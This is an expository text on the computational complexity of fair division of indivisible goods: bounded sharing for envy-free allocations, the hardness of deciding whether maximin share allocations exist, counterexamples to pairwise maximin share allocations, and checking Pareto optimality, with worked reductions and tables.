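Even when agents have different valuations, n − 1 sharings are enough for an envy-free (EF) allocation. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi start from an imaginary market in which every agent has the same budget. At suitable prices, each agent can spend their whole budget on the goods that give them the most value for money, so that every good is sold. Nobody envies anyone, since each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle.

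The market may split many goods, but agents can reduce the number by trading at the market prices. If Ann and Ben both own parts of the same two goods, they can exchange parts until one of them has none of one good left. Both keep the same value, and similar trades can remove longer loops of agents and goods.

Suppose we draw a line between each agent and every good she owns part of. If the resulting network of n agents and m goods has no loops, it has at most n + m − 1 lines. Of these, m connect the goods to their first owners, leaving at most n − 1 for additional owners.

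One sharing can make a large difference. The five goods in this earlier example have no proportional (PROP) allocation if each must stay whole:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose agent 1 gets g5 and 40% of g1, agent 2 gets g2, g3 and g4, and agent 3 gets the other 60% of g1. Agent 1 then values her own bundle at 12 and the others at 7 and 9. Agent 2 values hers at 15 and the others at 9.8 and 4.2. Agent 3 values hers at 12 and the others at 11 and 9. Each agent values her own bundle most, so the allocation is EF.

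Deciding whether fewer than n − 1 sharings suffice is hard in general, because it is already hard when all agents value the goods identically. In the 2024 revision of *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, Segal-Halevi, Bismuth and Ivan Bliznets prove that the problem stays NP-complete for up to n − 3 sharings even when no two agents have the same ratio of values for any two goods.

The construction is easiest to see with four agents and one sharing. Carol and Dan value only a boat. Alice and Bob value the boat at 2T and the other goods at the numbers of a Partition instance, which also add up to 2T. Carol and Dan must each own part of the boat, which uses up the one sharing. Alice and Bob each need T, a quarter of their total value, so they must split the other goods equally. In general, s + 1 agents share the boat, and the remaining n − s − 1 agents must divide the other goods equally. This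 is hard only if at least two agents remain, so s can be at most n − 3.

To make the ratios differ, the full construction multiplies the numbers by a huge factor L and gives each agent who doesn't share the boat a personal good worth 3L/8 to her and almost nothing to the others. The personal goods absorb small differences in value, but the small amounts total less than L, so they can't make up for a missing unit in the original numbers. Every value can then change by a small fraction of L without changing the answer, so the hardness doesn't depend on exact coincidences between the agents' values. A variant of the construction proves the same for n − 3 or fewer split goods.

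The 2024 revision leaves the cases of n − 2 sharings and n − 2 split goods open for valuations without equal ratios. The split-goods case is also open for arbitrary additive valuations. Even with three agents and one split good, no known result settles whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decide if a PROP allocation exists.

When every value is 0 or 1 and the number of agents is fixed, the problem is in P for any number of sharings or split goods. The algorithm counts goods by kind, as it does without sharing, but also tries every choice of which kinds to split and who gets a part. The parts enter the linear inequalities as fractions. If the number of agents is not fixed, the complexity is open for one or more sharings.

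The other case has three agents, and each good has a fixed value that each agent assigns to it unless she values it at 0. If all agents have the same total value V, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether splitting one good is enough for a PROP allocation. When the goods that all three want are together worth at most 2V/3, one split is always enough, because two agents can divide these goods while the third gets enough from the others. When they are worth more, the algorithm for identical agents divides them as evenly as possible with one split. One split is then enough exactly when the largest of the three bundles is below a threshold that depends on the other goods.

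### Minimal sharing with fractional Pareto optimality

The smallest number of sharings is easier to find if the allocation must also be fractionally Pareto optimal (fPO), meaning that no other allocation, even one that splits goods, makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi find it in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents when few goods have tied value ratios.

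Their algorithm uses the fact that an allocation is fPO exactly when one can give each agent a positive weight so that every good goes only to agents with the highest weighted value for it. The weights 4, 3 and 3 show that the allocation above is fPO:

| weighted values | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 (× 4) | 60 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| agent 2 (× 3) | 21 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 21 |
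| agent 3 (× 3) | 60 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Agents 1 and 3 tie for the highest value on g1, so they can share it. Every other good must go whole to the one agent with the highest value for it.

This restricts the ownership patterns, which record who owns part of which good but not how much. With two agents and no ties, the goods can be sorted by value ratio and cut at one point, which leaves 2m + 1 patterns, m + 1 where the cut splits no good and m where it splits one. The algorithm then adds the other agents one at a time. For each pattern and each earlier agent, it tries every threshold for the ratio of the two agents' values, and the new agent takes over that agent's goods above the threshold. With three agents, 20 goods and no ties, there are at most 216,000 patterns, compared with about 8 × 10¹⁶ if any group of agents could share any good.

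The algorithm discards patterns with more than n − 1 sharings. For each of the others, it solves a small set of linear inequalities to check whether some choice of fractions makes the allocation EF. At most 2(n − 1) fractions are unknown, however many goods there are. The algorithm then returns an EF allocation with the fewest sharings. The same search can instead minimise the number of split goods or their total value.

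Ties multiply the number of patterns, as they do for two agents without sharing. With sharing, a tied good can also be split between the two agents.

Requiring efficiency can also force a split that envy-freeness alone doesn't need. In the earlier example, Alice values five goods at 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and Bob values them at 80, 72, 61, 51 and 41. An EF allocation exists without splitting any good, but every allocation that is both EF and fPO splits the fourth good, giving Alice between 20% and about 22.5% of it.

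The table gives the complexity of deciding whether an EF allocation exists when the number of agents is a fixed n ≥ 3. "No ties" means that no two agents have the same ratio of values for any two goods.

| allowed at most | identical | 0/1 values | no ties | no ties, with fPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 sharings or split goods | always exists | always exists | always exists | always exists |
| n − 2 split goods | polynomial | polynomial | open | polynomial |
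| n − 2 sharings | NP-complete | polynomial | open | polynomial |
| n − 3 or fewer of either | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi found that more than half of the real Spliddit instances they tested had a fair fPO allocation with fewer than n − 1 sharings, the number needed in the worst case.

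## How hard is it to decide whether a maximin share allocation exists?

Siblings who refuse to own a house jointly need a fairness standard that can be met more often than proportionality (PROP). In 2011 the economist Eric Budish proposed one based on the maximin share (MMS), the most an agent can secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the one she values least. In an MMS allocation, every agent values her bundle at least as much as her maximin share.

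The table shows the shares in the earlier five-good instance without a PROP allocation. The last column gives a division that secures each one.

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | a third of the total | share | secured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9⅓ | 6 | {g1}, {g5}, {g2, g3, g4} |
| agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9⅔ | 7 | {g1}, {g2, g5}, {g3, g4} |
| agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10⅔ | 6 | {g1}, {g2, g3}, {g4, g5} |

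Agent 2 can't secure more than 7, because when five goods are split into three bundles, some bundle has at most one good. If agent 1 gets g5, agent 2 gets g2, g3 and g4, and agent 3 gets g1, their bundles are worth 6, 15 and 20 to them, so this is an MMS allocation. The worst of n bundles is never worth more than the average, so every PROP allocation is also an MMS allocation.

### Easy existence, hard search and checking

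For two agents, an MMS allocation always exists, because cut and choose produces one. The agent who cuts makes the less valuable bundle worth as much as possible to her, so she gets her share whichever bundle remains. The other agent takes a bundle worth at least half the total to her, and no share exceeds half. An MMS allocation also exists for any number of agents with identical valuations, because the division that determines their common share gives each of them at least that much.

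Finding the best division is still hard. Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître showed in 2014 that computing the maximin share is NP-hard even for two identical agents. Suppose both agents value the goods at the numbers of a Partition instance with total 2T. Each agent's share is T exactly when the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums. For goods worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the share is 15. The greedy rule, which gives each good in decreasing order of value to the agent with the less valuable bundle, produces bundles worth 17 and 13. This allocation is EFX, but the agent with 13 doesn't get her maximin share.

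Finding an MMS allocation is at least as hard as computing the maximin share, because when agents are identical, the least valuable bundle in such an allocation is worth exactly the share. Aziz and colleagues, who studied maximin shares through scheduling problems, state that finding an MMS allocation is strongly NP-hard when the number of agents is part of the input. If q identical agents divide goods whose values are the numbers in a 3-Partition instance, the share is B exactly when the numbers can be split into q triples that each sum to B, and any MMS allocation then consists of such triples.

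Checking a given allocation is hard too. Gupta and Seetharaman (2026), in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᵖ-complete*, prove that it is coNP-complete. A short proof that an allocation is not MMS consists of an agent and a division in which she values every bundle above the one she holds. Their hardness proof uses three agents, two of whom value nothing, but a similar construction works for two identical agents:

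1. Take a Partition instance with total 2T and create a good worth twice each number. These number goods are worth 4T together.
2. Add two goods worth 2T − 1 each. Agent 1 holds both of them, worth 4T − 2, and agent 2 holds the number goods.
3. All the goods are worth 8T − 2, so the share is 4T − 1 if they split equally and 4T − 2 otherwise.
4. In an equal split, the two added goods lie in different bundles. Together they would need exactly 1 more, and every number good is worth at least 2.
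5. Each bundle then has number goods worth 2T, which solves the Partition instance.

So the allocation is MMS exactly when the Partition instance has no solution. For example, the numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 give number goods worth 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8 and two added goods worth 29 each. Agent 1's bundle is worth 58, but her maximin share is 59, because she could put goods worth 29, 16 and 14 in one bundle and the rest in the other. For the numbers 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5, the added goods are worth 31 each. Agent 1's bundle is worth 62, and her maximin share is also 62 because no selection of the numbers sums to 16.

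For envy-freeness (EF) with two identical agents, it is the other way round: existence is NP-complete, and checking takes one comparison.

### Polynomial time with an NP oracle

Nobody knows how to verify an MMS allocation quickly, so unlike an EF allocation, it does not serve as a short proof that one exists. We therefore need a larger class than NP to describe the complexity of MMS existence.

The class Δ₂ᵖ, also written P^NP, contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. The algorithm can choose each question based on earlier answers. In practice, a good optimisation program can serve as the oracle.

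Zbigniew Lonc and Miroslaw Truszczynski showed in 2020 that deciding whether an MMS allocation exists is in Δ₂ᵖ. Their algorithm first finds each agent's share by binary search. Each step asks whether she can divide the goods into n bundles worth at least t each to her, which is an NP question because such a division proves a "yes". Once the algorithm has all the shares, it asks one more NP question, whether some allocation gives every agent at least her share. For three agents whose whole-number values each add up to 1,000, no share exceeds 333, so nine questions per agent and one final question are enough, 28 in all.

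The class Θ₂ᵖ allows only a number of questions that grows logarithmically with the input length. This is enough to decide MMS existence if all values are small. An algorithm can search for K, the sum of all the shares, instead of finding each share separately. It asks, for different values of t, whether the agents can each choose a division so that the values of their worst bundles add up to at least t. The final question is whether there are divisions for which this sum is K, together with an allocation that gives every agent a bundle she values at least as much as the worst bundle in her own division. Since the sum is K, each of these divisions must secure its agent's full share. In the example with totals of 1,000, this takes 11 questions instead of 28.

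Both classes contain all of NP and coNP. If a Δ₂ᵖ-complete problem were in NP or coNP, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. So such a problem probably has no short proofs in general, for either "yes" or "no" answers.

Bouveret and Lemaître asked how hard MMS existence is when they published their results in 2014. They could prove NP-hardness only for a wider class of valuations, in which a pair of goods can be worth more or less than its two parts. For additive valuations, nobody had ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm until Gupta and Seetharaman proved three results:

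- With five agents, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete.
- With three agents, it is weakly coNP-hard.
- With any number of agents, it is strongly coNP-hard even if there are only two agent types.

### Nine goods without an MMS allocation

All three proofs start from instances that have no MMS allocation. Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang found the first such instance in 2014, and Uriel Feige, Ariel Sapir and Laliv Tauber published this smaller one in 2021:

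| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | g6 | g7 | g8 | g9 | all goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 | 120 |
| agent 2 | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 | 120 |
| agent 3 | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 | 120 |
| highest value | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 | 122 |

Every agent's share is 40, since each can divide the goods into three bundles worth 40:

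- agent 1: {g1, g2, g3}, {g4, g5, g6}, {g7, g8, g9};
- agent 2: {g1, g4, g7}, {g2, g5, g8}, {g3, g6, g9};
- agent 3: {g2, g4}, {g3, g5, g7}, {g1, g6, g8, g9}.

The last row of the table helps to show that no allocation gives all three agents at least 40. Each bundle in such an allocation would be worth at least 40 at the highest values. These total 122, so the bundles would be worth either 40, 41 and 41, or 40, 40 and 42. The first case is impossible because the only sets worth 41 are {26, 10, 4, 1}, {23, 13, 4, 1} and {20, 16, 4, 1}, which all contain 4 and 1. In the second case, listing the sets worth 40 shows that the only possible divisions are the three above.

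None of these divisions can give every agent their maximin share, because the two agents who did not make the division both need the same bundle. In agent 1's division, agents 2 and 3 value {g1, g2, g3} and {g4, g5, g6} at 39 each, so both need the third bundle. Agents 1 and 3 both need {g3, g6, g9} in agent 2's division, and agents 1 and 2 both need {g2, g4} in agent 3's.

According to Hummel (2023), in *On Lower Bounds for Maximin Share Guarantees*, Feige, Sapir and Tauber proved that n agents with at most n + 5 goods always have a maximin share (MMS) allocation. An instance with three agents and no MMS allocation therefore needs at least nine goods.

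### The three-agent reduction

Gupta and Seetharaman combine the nine goods with a three-way version of Partition, which asks whether whole numbers that add up to 3T can be split into three groups that each add up to T. This version is NP-complete, because adding the number T to a Partition instance with total 2T produces an equivalent three-way instance.

For each number w, the reduction adds a good that all three agents value at 121w. The factor 121 is one more than the total value of the nine goods, so a difference of 1 in the numbers is worth more than all nine goods together. An MMS allocation exists exactly when the numbers can't be split.

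Suppose first that they can. Each agent can add one group of number goods to each bundle of her own division of the nine goods, so her share is 121T + 40, a third of the total. In any allocation, there are two possibilities:

- Some agent's number goods represent a sum of at most T − 1. Even with all nine other goods, she has at most 121(T − 1) + 120 = 121T − 1, which is less than her share.
- Each agent's number goods represent a sum of exactly T. Each then needs 40 from the nine goods, which is impossible.

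So there is no MMS allocation.

Now suppose the numbers can't be split equally. Divide them into three groups so that the smallest sum, a, is as large as possible. Among all such divisions, choose one with the fewest groups of sum a. Since a is less than T, one or two groups have this sum.

If there is one, its owner also gets all nine goods, for a total value of 121a + 120. No agent's maximin share is larger than this, because every division of the goods has a bundle whose numbers sum to at most a. Each of the other agents has at least 121(a + 1), which is more.

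If there are two, their owners divide the nine goods by cut and choose. Every division of all the goods has either a bundle whose numbers sum to less than a or at least two bundles whose numbers sum to exactly a. An agent's maximin share is therefore at most 121a plus what she could secure by dividing the nine goods into two bundles. After cut and choose, both owners have at least that much, and the third agent again has at least 121(a + 1).

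For example, the numbers 15, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 split into {15}, {8, 7} and {6, 5, 4}, which each sum to 15. Each agent's share is 121 × 15 + 40 = 1,855, and the 15 goods have no MMS allocation. The numbers 16, 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5 total 48 but can't be split into three equal sums. The best division has sums of 15, 16 and 17. The agent with the sum of 15 also gets the nine goods, for a total value of 1,935, while the others have 1,936 and 2,057.

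The agents disagree about only six goods, and only by 1. The hardness is only weak, because when the number of agents is fixed and the values are small, dynamic programming can compute every agent's maximin share, and the programme for PROP existence can then use these shares as thresholds.

### Many agents with small values

For strong hardness, Gupta and Seetharaman replace the nine goods with a family of instances that Feige, Sapir and Tauber constructed for any number of agents from four up. With four agents there are 13 goods, whose base values form a grid:

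| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 | column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | – | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| row 2 | 6 | 4 | – | 7 |
| row 3 | 6 | – | 4 | 7 |
| row 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Every row and every column adds up to 17. The agents' values are four times the entries, with small changes. Two "row agents" value the three 5s in the bottom row at 19 each instead of 20, and the corner good at 11 instead of 8. To them every row is worth 68. Two "column agents" make the same changes in the last column, so to them every column is worth 68. Each agent's maximin share is therefore 68.

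A bundle with a base value of 16 or less is worth at most 67 to anyone, so in an MMS allocation every bundle would have a base value of exactly 17. A row agent with a bottom-row good but not the corner good would then get less than their maximin share. Since only one agent can hold the corner good, at least one row agent has no bottom-row goods, and at least one column agent has no goods from the last column.

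Feige, Sapir and Tauber proved that in every division into bundles of base value 17, either every bundle has one good from the bottom row, or every bundle has one from the last column, or some bundle has goods from both that row and that column but not the corner good. The agents without such goods rule out the first two cases, and in the third the owner of that bundle falls short of her maximin share whichever type she is.

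The reduction now starts from 3-Partition instead of the three-way puzzle. With q agents, each number w becomes a good worth L × w to everyone, where L is one more than the total value of the grid goods (273 for four agents). If the numbers can be split into q triples that each sum to B, each agent would need her full share of the grid goods, so no MMS allocation exists.

If no such triples exist, some agents get number goods with the lowest sum, and only they need the grid goods. If there are at most q − 2 of these agents, they can all be row agents, who have the same valuation and can use a single division. If there are q − 1, then q − 2 can be row agents and the other a column agent, who picks her favourite bundle, which is worth at least the average to her.

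The hardness is strong because all values are at most a fixed power of q, and it holds with only two agent types. The same argument, applied to the puzzle of splitting a list of numbers into four groups of equal sum, shows that MMS existence is weakly coNP-hard for four agents.

The reduction also limits how well an algorithm can approximate the best possible allocation. Aziz and colleagues define the optimal MMS ratio of an instance as the largest α for which some allocation gives every agent at least α times her maximin share. If the triples exist, every allocation leaves some agent at least 1 short of her share, so the ratio is less than 1. With four agents and B = 20, the share is 273 × 20 + 68 = 5,528 and the ratio is at most 5,527/5,528. If the triples don't exist, the ratio is at least 1. Because the values are small, a fully polynomial approximation scheme could distinguish the two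 cases, so none exists unless P = NP.

For a fixed number of agents, Aziz and colleagues give a polynomial-time approximation scheme, though its running time may grow quickly as the error shrinks. Gupta and Seetharaman leave open whether such a scheme exists when the number of agents is not fixed. It is easier to guarantee every agent a constant fraction of her share, and in 2025 Xin Huang and Shengwei Zhou gave an algorithm that guarantees a fraction as close as desired to 7/9. No algorithm can guarantee more than 39/40, because in the nine-good instance some agent always gets at most 39 when her share is 40.

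### Five agents and the rigid grid

The proof for five agents uses a 5 × 5 grid that David Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang designed. Its main entries, in sixteenths of a row's total, are:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 | column 4 | column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 15 | – | – | – | 1 |
| row 2 | – | 14 | – | – | 2 |
| row 3 | – | – | 12 | – | 4 |
| row 4 | – | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| row 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

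These values alone allow many ways to make five equal bundles, partly because the three goods worth 1 are interchangeable. The full grid changes the entries in the last row and column by tiny amounts and adds six tiny goods next to the diagonal, so that the only ways to make five equal bundles are to take the five rows or the five columns. The bundle with the top-left good must contain the last good in either the top row or the left column, and only the tiny goods from that same row or column fill the remaining gap exactly. If this bundle is a row, the others must be rows too, and likewise for columns. To make all 19 values whole numbers, Gupta and Seetharaman scale the grid until each row totals 2⁷⁵⁰, a number with 226 digits.

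They first use the grid to show that the problem is NP-hard. Take a Partition instance with total 2T, and let s be the value of a row after further scaling. Three "puzzle agents" and two "row agents" value the rows and columns slightly differently:

| | rows 1–4, each | row 5 | columns 1–4, each | column 5 | all number goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| puzzle agents | s − T | s + 2T | s | s − 2T | 2T |
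| row agents | s | s | s − 1 | s + 4 | 0 |

Every agent's maximin share is s. A row agent can guarantee s by dividing the grid into rows, and a puzzle agent can do so by dividing it into columns and adding all the number goods to column 5. An MMS allocation must divide the grid by rows or columns, because any other division leaves some agent too far below s for the remaining goods to make up the difference. Dividing by columns fails because both row agents would need column 5. If the grid is divided by rows, at least two puzzle agents get a row worth s − T. Each of them needs number goods worth T to reach s, so the number goods must split equally.

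The proof of Δ₂ᵖ-hardness makes one agent's share depend on the best solution to a puzzle. The puzzle is to put 4k numbers into k numbered groups of four with equal sums, and the input always has at least one solution. A score ranks the solutions in a fixed order, and the question is whether the highest-scoring solution puts the last number in the last group.

The reduction creates a good for each pair of a number and a group, so holding a good means putting that number in that group. Two row agents again force a division by rows, and a third agent needs row 5. The other two do the following:

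- The solver gets a row that falls short of her share by exactly the value of a valid solution. She needs the goods that make up a solution, and she loses 1 if it puts the last number outside the last group, so she must hold one that puts it there.
- The judge can secure the most by dividing the grid into columns, adding the goods of a solution to column 1 and the other pair goods to column 2. Her worst bundle is then column 2, worth s plus the solution's score. Her share is therefore s plus the highest possible score.

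In an MMS allocation, the judge gets row 1 and at most the pair goods that the solver doesn't hold, which are worth s plus the score of the solver's solution. This reaches her share only if the solver holds the highest-scoring solution. An MMS allocation therefore exists exactly when that solution puts the last number in the last group. Gupta and Seetharaman designed the strategy, and ChatGPT worked out the scaling factors and the small changes to the grid.

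Ronald de Haan independently reached related results with a different construction. According to Gupta and Seetharaman, he reports in a preprint that the problem is already Δ₂ᵖ-complete for four agents with three different valuations, and Θ₂ᵖ-complete for any number of agents when the values are small. The preprint is preliminary, and de Haan told them that he still intended to finish verifying the results. For three agents, the problem is known to be coNP-hard and in Δ₂ᵖ, but its exact complexity is still open.

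| agents | values of any size | small values |
|---|---|---|
| two, or any number of identical agents | always exists | always exists |
| three | coNP-hard | polynomial |
| four | coNP-hard (Δ₂ᵖ-complete in de Haan's preprint) | polynomial |
| five | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial |
| any number | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-hard (Θ₂ᵖ-complete in de Haan's preprint) |

An algorithm that decides existence wouldn't necessarily help to find an MMS allocation. If the shares were part of the input, one could assign the goods one at a time, testing after each step whether a solution remains. But the existence problem takes only the values as input, and changing them to record an assignment also changes the shares. Finding an MMS allocation can be among the hardest problems in Δ₂ᵖ even when one is certain to exist. *The Complexity of Computing Maximin Share Allocations on Graphs* (Greco and Scarcello, 2020)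 proves this for goods that are points of a network, where every bundle must be connected, even for identical agents.

### The pairwise maximin share

The pairwise maximin share (PMMS) applies the same idea to two agents at a time. An agent pools her bundle with another agent's, divides the pool into two parts as evenly as she can, and takes the value of the less valuable part as her threshold. An allocation is PMMS if every agent's bundle meets her threshold against every other agent.

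If every good has positive value, each PMMS allocation is EFX. If an agent still envied another bundle after one good was removed from it, moving that good to her own bundle would make both bundles worth more to her than her current one, which violates PMMS. The converse fails, since the greedy bundles worth 17 and 13 are EFX but each agent's threshold is 15.

With two agents, PMMS is the same as MMS, so a PMMS allocation always exists. The construction with two added goods shows that checking whether a given allocation is PMMS is coNP-hard. For identical agents, an allocation that minimizes the sum of the squared bundle values is PMMS. If an agent fell short of her threshold against another, dividing their pooled goods again would bring the two values closer together and reduce the sum.

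Whether pairwise maximin share (PMMS) allocations exist for all additive valuations was open until September 2026. Byrka, Malinka and Ponitka, in *Probing EFX via PMMS*, had found a counterexample with three agents, but two of its valuations were not additive. Aziz (2026), in *Pairwise Maximin Share Allocations Need Not Exist*, then gave an additive counterexample with four agents and 52 goods, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had found. He describes the three-agent case as open, but at about the same time two other papers settled it with counterexamples that have three agents and nine goods, one by Paul Gölz and the other, *Non-Existence of PMMS Allocations and a 4/3-PMMS Guarantee for Additive Chores*, by Bei, Lin and colleagues (2026). Three is therefore the smallest number of agents for which a PMMS allocation can fail to exist.

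The instance in Bei and colleagues' paper is:

| | g1 | g2 | g3 | g4 | g5 | g6 | g7 | g8 | g9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 80 | 63 | 73 | 77 | 81 | 66 | 72 | 60 | 83 |
| agent 2 | 86 | 60 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 75 | 73 | 66 | 80 |
| agent 3 | 85 | 60 | 63 | 75 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 61 | 81 |

Every agent needs three goods because all the values lie between 60 and 86. An agent with two goods has at most 172, and some other agent then has at least four goods. Those two agents' goods could be pooled and split into two parts of at least three goods, each worth at least 180. An agent with fewer than two goods falls short in the same way. This leaves 1,680 allocations, and a computer check shows that all of them fail.

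The allocation that comes closest gives g2, g3 and g9 to agent 1, g5, g6 and g7 to agent 2, and g1, g4 and g8 to agent 3. Agent 2's goods are worth 226 to her, but she could divide her goods and agent 3's into {g1, g6, g8} and {g4, g5, g7}, worth 227 each, so she gets 226/227 of her threshold. Gölz's paper gives an instance in which no allocation gives every agent more than 78/79 of her thresholds. But an allocation that gives every agent about 78% of her thresholds always exists.

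Bei and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a PMMS allocation exists. The last step of their proof turns chores into goods. For chores, an agent's threshold is the lowest cost she can achieve for the more costly part of the pool, and her own bundle must not cost more. Given n agents and m chores, let K be one more than the highest total cost of all the chores to any agent. The reduction has two parts:

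1. Replace each chore that costs an agent c with a good worth K − c to her.
2. Add (n − 1)m goods worth K to everyone, which makes nm goods in total.

In a PMMS allocation of these goods, everyone must get exactly m. Otherwise some agent would have r < m goods and another at least r + 2. The first agent could split their combined goods into two parts of at least r + 1 goods, each worth more to her than rK, the most her own bundle can be worth. When everyone has m goods, a bundle's value is mK minus the cost of the chores it represents, so more value means lower cost. The added goods can make all the bundles the same size, so a PMMS allocation of the goods exists exactly when one exists for the chores.

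For example, suppose two identical agents have chores that cost 3, 2 and 2. Then K is 8, and the goods are worth 5, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 8. If one agent gets the chore that costs 3 and the other gets the remaining two, the corresponding bundles of goods are {5, 8, 8} and {6, 6, 8}, worth 21 and 20. The chore allocation and the goods allocation are both PMMS.

This reduction also produces counterexamples for goods. The chore instances without an EFX allocation in *EFX for Additive Chores* have no PMMS allocation either, because PMMS implies EFX for chores too. Aziz built his 52-good instance by adapting one of these, which has 13 chores and four agents. The reduction adds the other 39 goods. Gupta and Seetharaman use similar padding to turn goods instances into chore instances, which shows that their hardness results for MMS existence also hold for chores.

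The hardness comes from a 2023 result by Hadi Hosseini, Aghaheybat Mammadov and Tomasz Wąs, who proved that deciding whether an EFX allocation exists is NP-complete for instances that mix goods and chores and have lexicographic valuations. Bei and colleagues show that EFX and PMMS are equivalent on these instances, because the most important item in a pool determines which part an agent prefers. They then turn the mixed items into chores by subtracting each value from a large constant and adding chores whose disutility is exactly that constant. The values are powers of two, so the proof doesn't cover small values, and it doesn't cover a fixed number of agents either.

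The exact complexity of deciding whether a pairwise maximin share (PMMS) allocation exists is open. The oracle algorithm for MMS computes every share before looking for an allocation, but PMMS thresholds depend on the allocation, so they can't be computed in advance. The known upper bound is Σ₂ᵖ, which contains Δ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether an envy-free and Pareto optimal allocation exists is also in Σ₂ᵖ.

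## What does a requirement of efficiency add?

A fair allocation can still waste value. Suppose Alice values goods a, b, c and d at 4, 1, 3 and 2, and Bob values them at 1, 4, 2 and 3. If Alice gets a and d and Bob gets b and c, each has 6 out of a total of 10, so the allocation is envy-free (EF). But if Alice trades d for Bob's c, each has 7.

An allocation is Pareto optimal (PO) if no other allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off. This requirement excludes the first allocation. A stricter requirement is maximum total welfare, where total welfare is the sum of the agents' values for their own bundles. Every allocation with maximum welfare is PO, since an improvement that harmed nobody would raise the sum.

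With additive valuations, maximum welfare is easy to check, because it only requires that each good go to an agent who values it most. But it favours agents who report slightly larger numbers. In the earlier example with five goods, Alice and Bob value g1 equally, and Bob values each of the others slightly more than Alice does. A welfare-maximising allocation therefore gives him every good except perhaps g1, so Alice envies him. PO does not depend on comparisons between agents' numbers, but it is much harder to check.

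### Checking Pareto optimality

When agents have identical valuations, every allocation is Pareto optimal, since any gain for one agent is a loss for another. Pareto optimality is also easy to check when all values are 0 or 1, because it only requires that every good someone values goes to an agent who values it.

For two agents with different valuations, the check is coNP-complete. Xiaolin Bu and Biaoshuai Tao prove this in *Fair and Efficient Allocations* by a reduction from Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target k. If the numbers total S, the reduction (with all values doubled to keep them whole) works as follows:

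1. For each number, create a good that Alice and Bob both value at twice that number. Alice holds all of these.
2. Create a good x worth 2k + 1 to Alice and 2k to Bob, and a good y worth 2(S − k) − 1 to Alice and 2(S − k) to Bob. Bob holds both.

Each bundle is worth 2S to both agents, so the allocation is EF. If Alice takes x, Bob needs number goods worth at least 2k in return, and Alice can give up at most 2k + 1 without losing value. The number goods have even values, so she must give him goods worth exactly 2k, which leaves her with a gain of 1. If she takes only y, Bob needs number goods worth more than y is worth to her, so she loses. If she takes both, Bob needs all the number goods, and neither agent gains. The allocation is therefore PO exactly when no subset of the numbers sums to k.

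For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the target 12, the instance is:

| | Alice holds | Alice holds | Alice holds | Alice holds | x (Bob holds) | y (Bob holds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Bob | 6 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 24 | 26 |

Alice can trade Bob the goods worth 6 and 18 for x, which raises her value from 50 to 51 and leaves his at 50. If the target is 15, no selection of goods adds up to it, so the allocation is Pareto optimal.

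Such instances are hard only when the numbers are large. If the values are small and the number of agents is fixed, a dynamic programme can list every combination of values the agents can reach and check whether any improves on the given allocation.

With many agents, checking PO can be hard even when the values are small. *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (de Keijzer, 2008) proves that the problem is coNP-complete for additive valuations. The proof turns a logical formula into an allocation that the agents can improve only by choosing truth values that satisfy every clause. Haris Aziz, Péter Biró and colleagues showed in 2019 that a polynomial-time algorithm can check PO if every value is one of two fixed positive numbers, but that the problem is coNP-complete with three fixed numbers. Bu and Tao prove that it is also coNP-complete when the values are 0, 1 and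 2.

The idea is easiest to see in their version with values from 0 to 3. It starts from a network with t points on the left and t on the right, in which every link joins a left point to a right point. Deciding whether some of the points and links form a network in which every point has exactly three links is NP-complete. The reduction creates one agent for each point and two more, Carol and Dan:

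| agent | holds | also values |
|---|---|---|
| left point | a good for each of its links, worth 1 each | one of Dan's goods, a different one for each left point, at 3 |
| right point | one good worth 3 | the goods for its links, at 1 each |
| Carol | t − 1 goods worth 3 each and one worth 2 | the right points' own goods, at 3 each |
| Dan | t goods worth 3 each | all of Carol's goods, at 3 each |

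The total value can rise only if Carol gives Dan a good that she values at 2 and he values at 3. If no one is to be worse off, the goods must then move in a ring. Dan gives goods to some left agents, each of whom gives up exactly three link goods. Each right agent involved receives exactly three of these link goods and gives Carol a good worth 3, and Carol gives Dan as many goods as he lost. The link goods that change hands form the required network.

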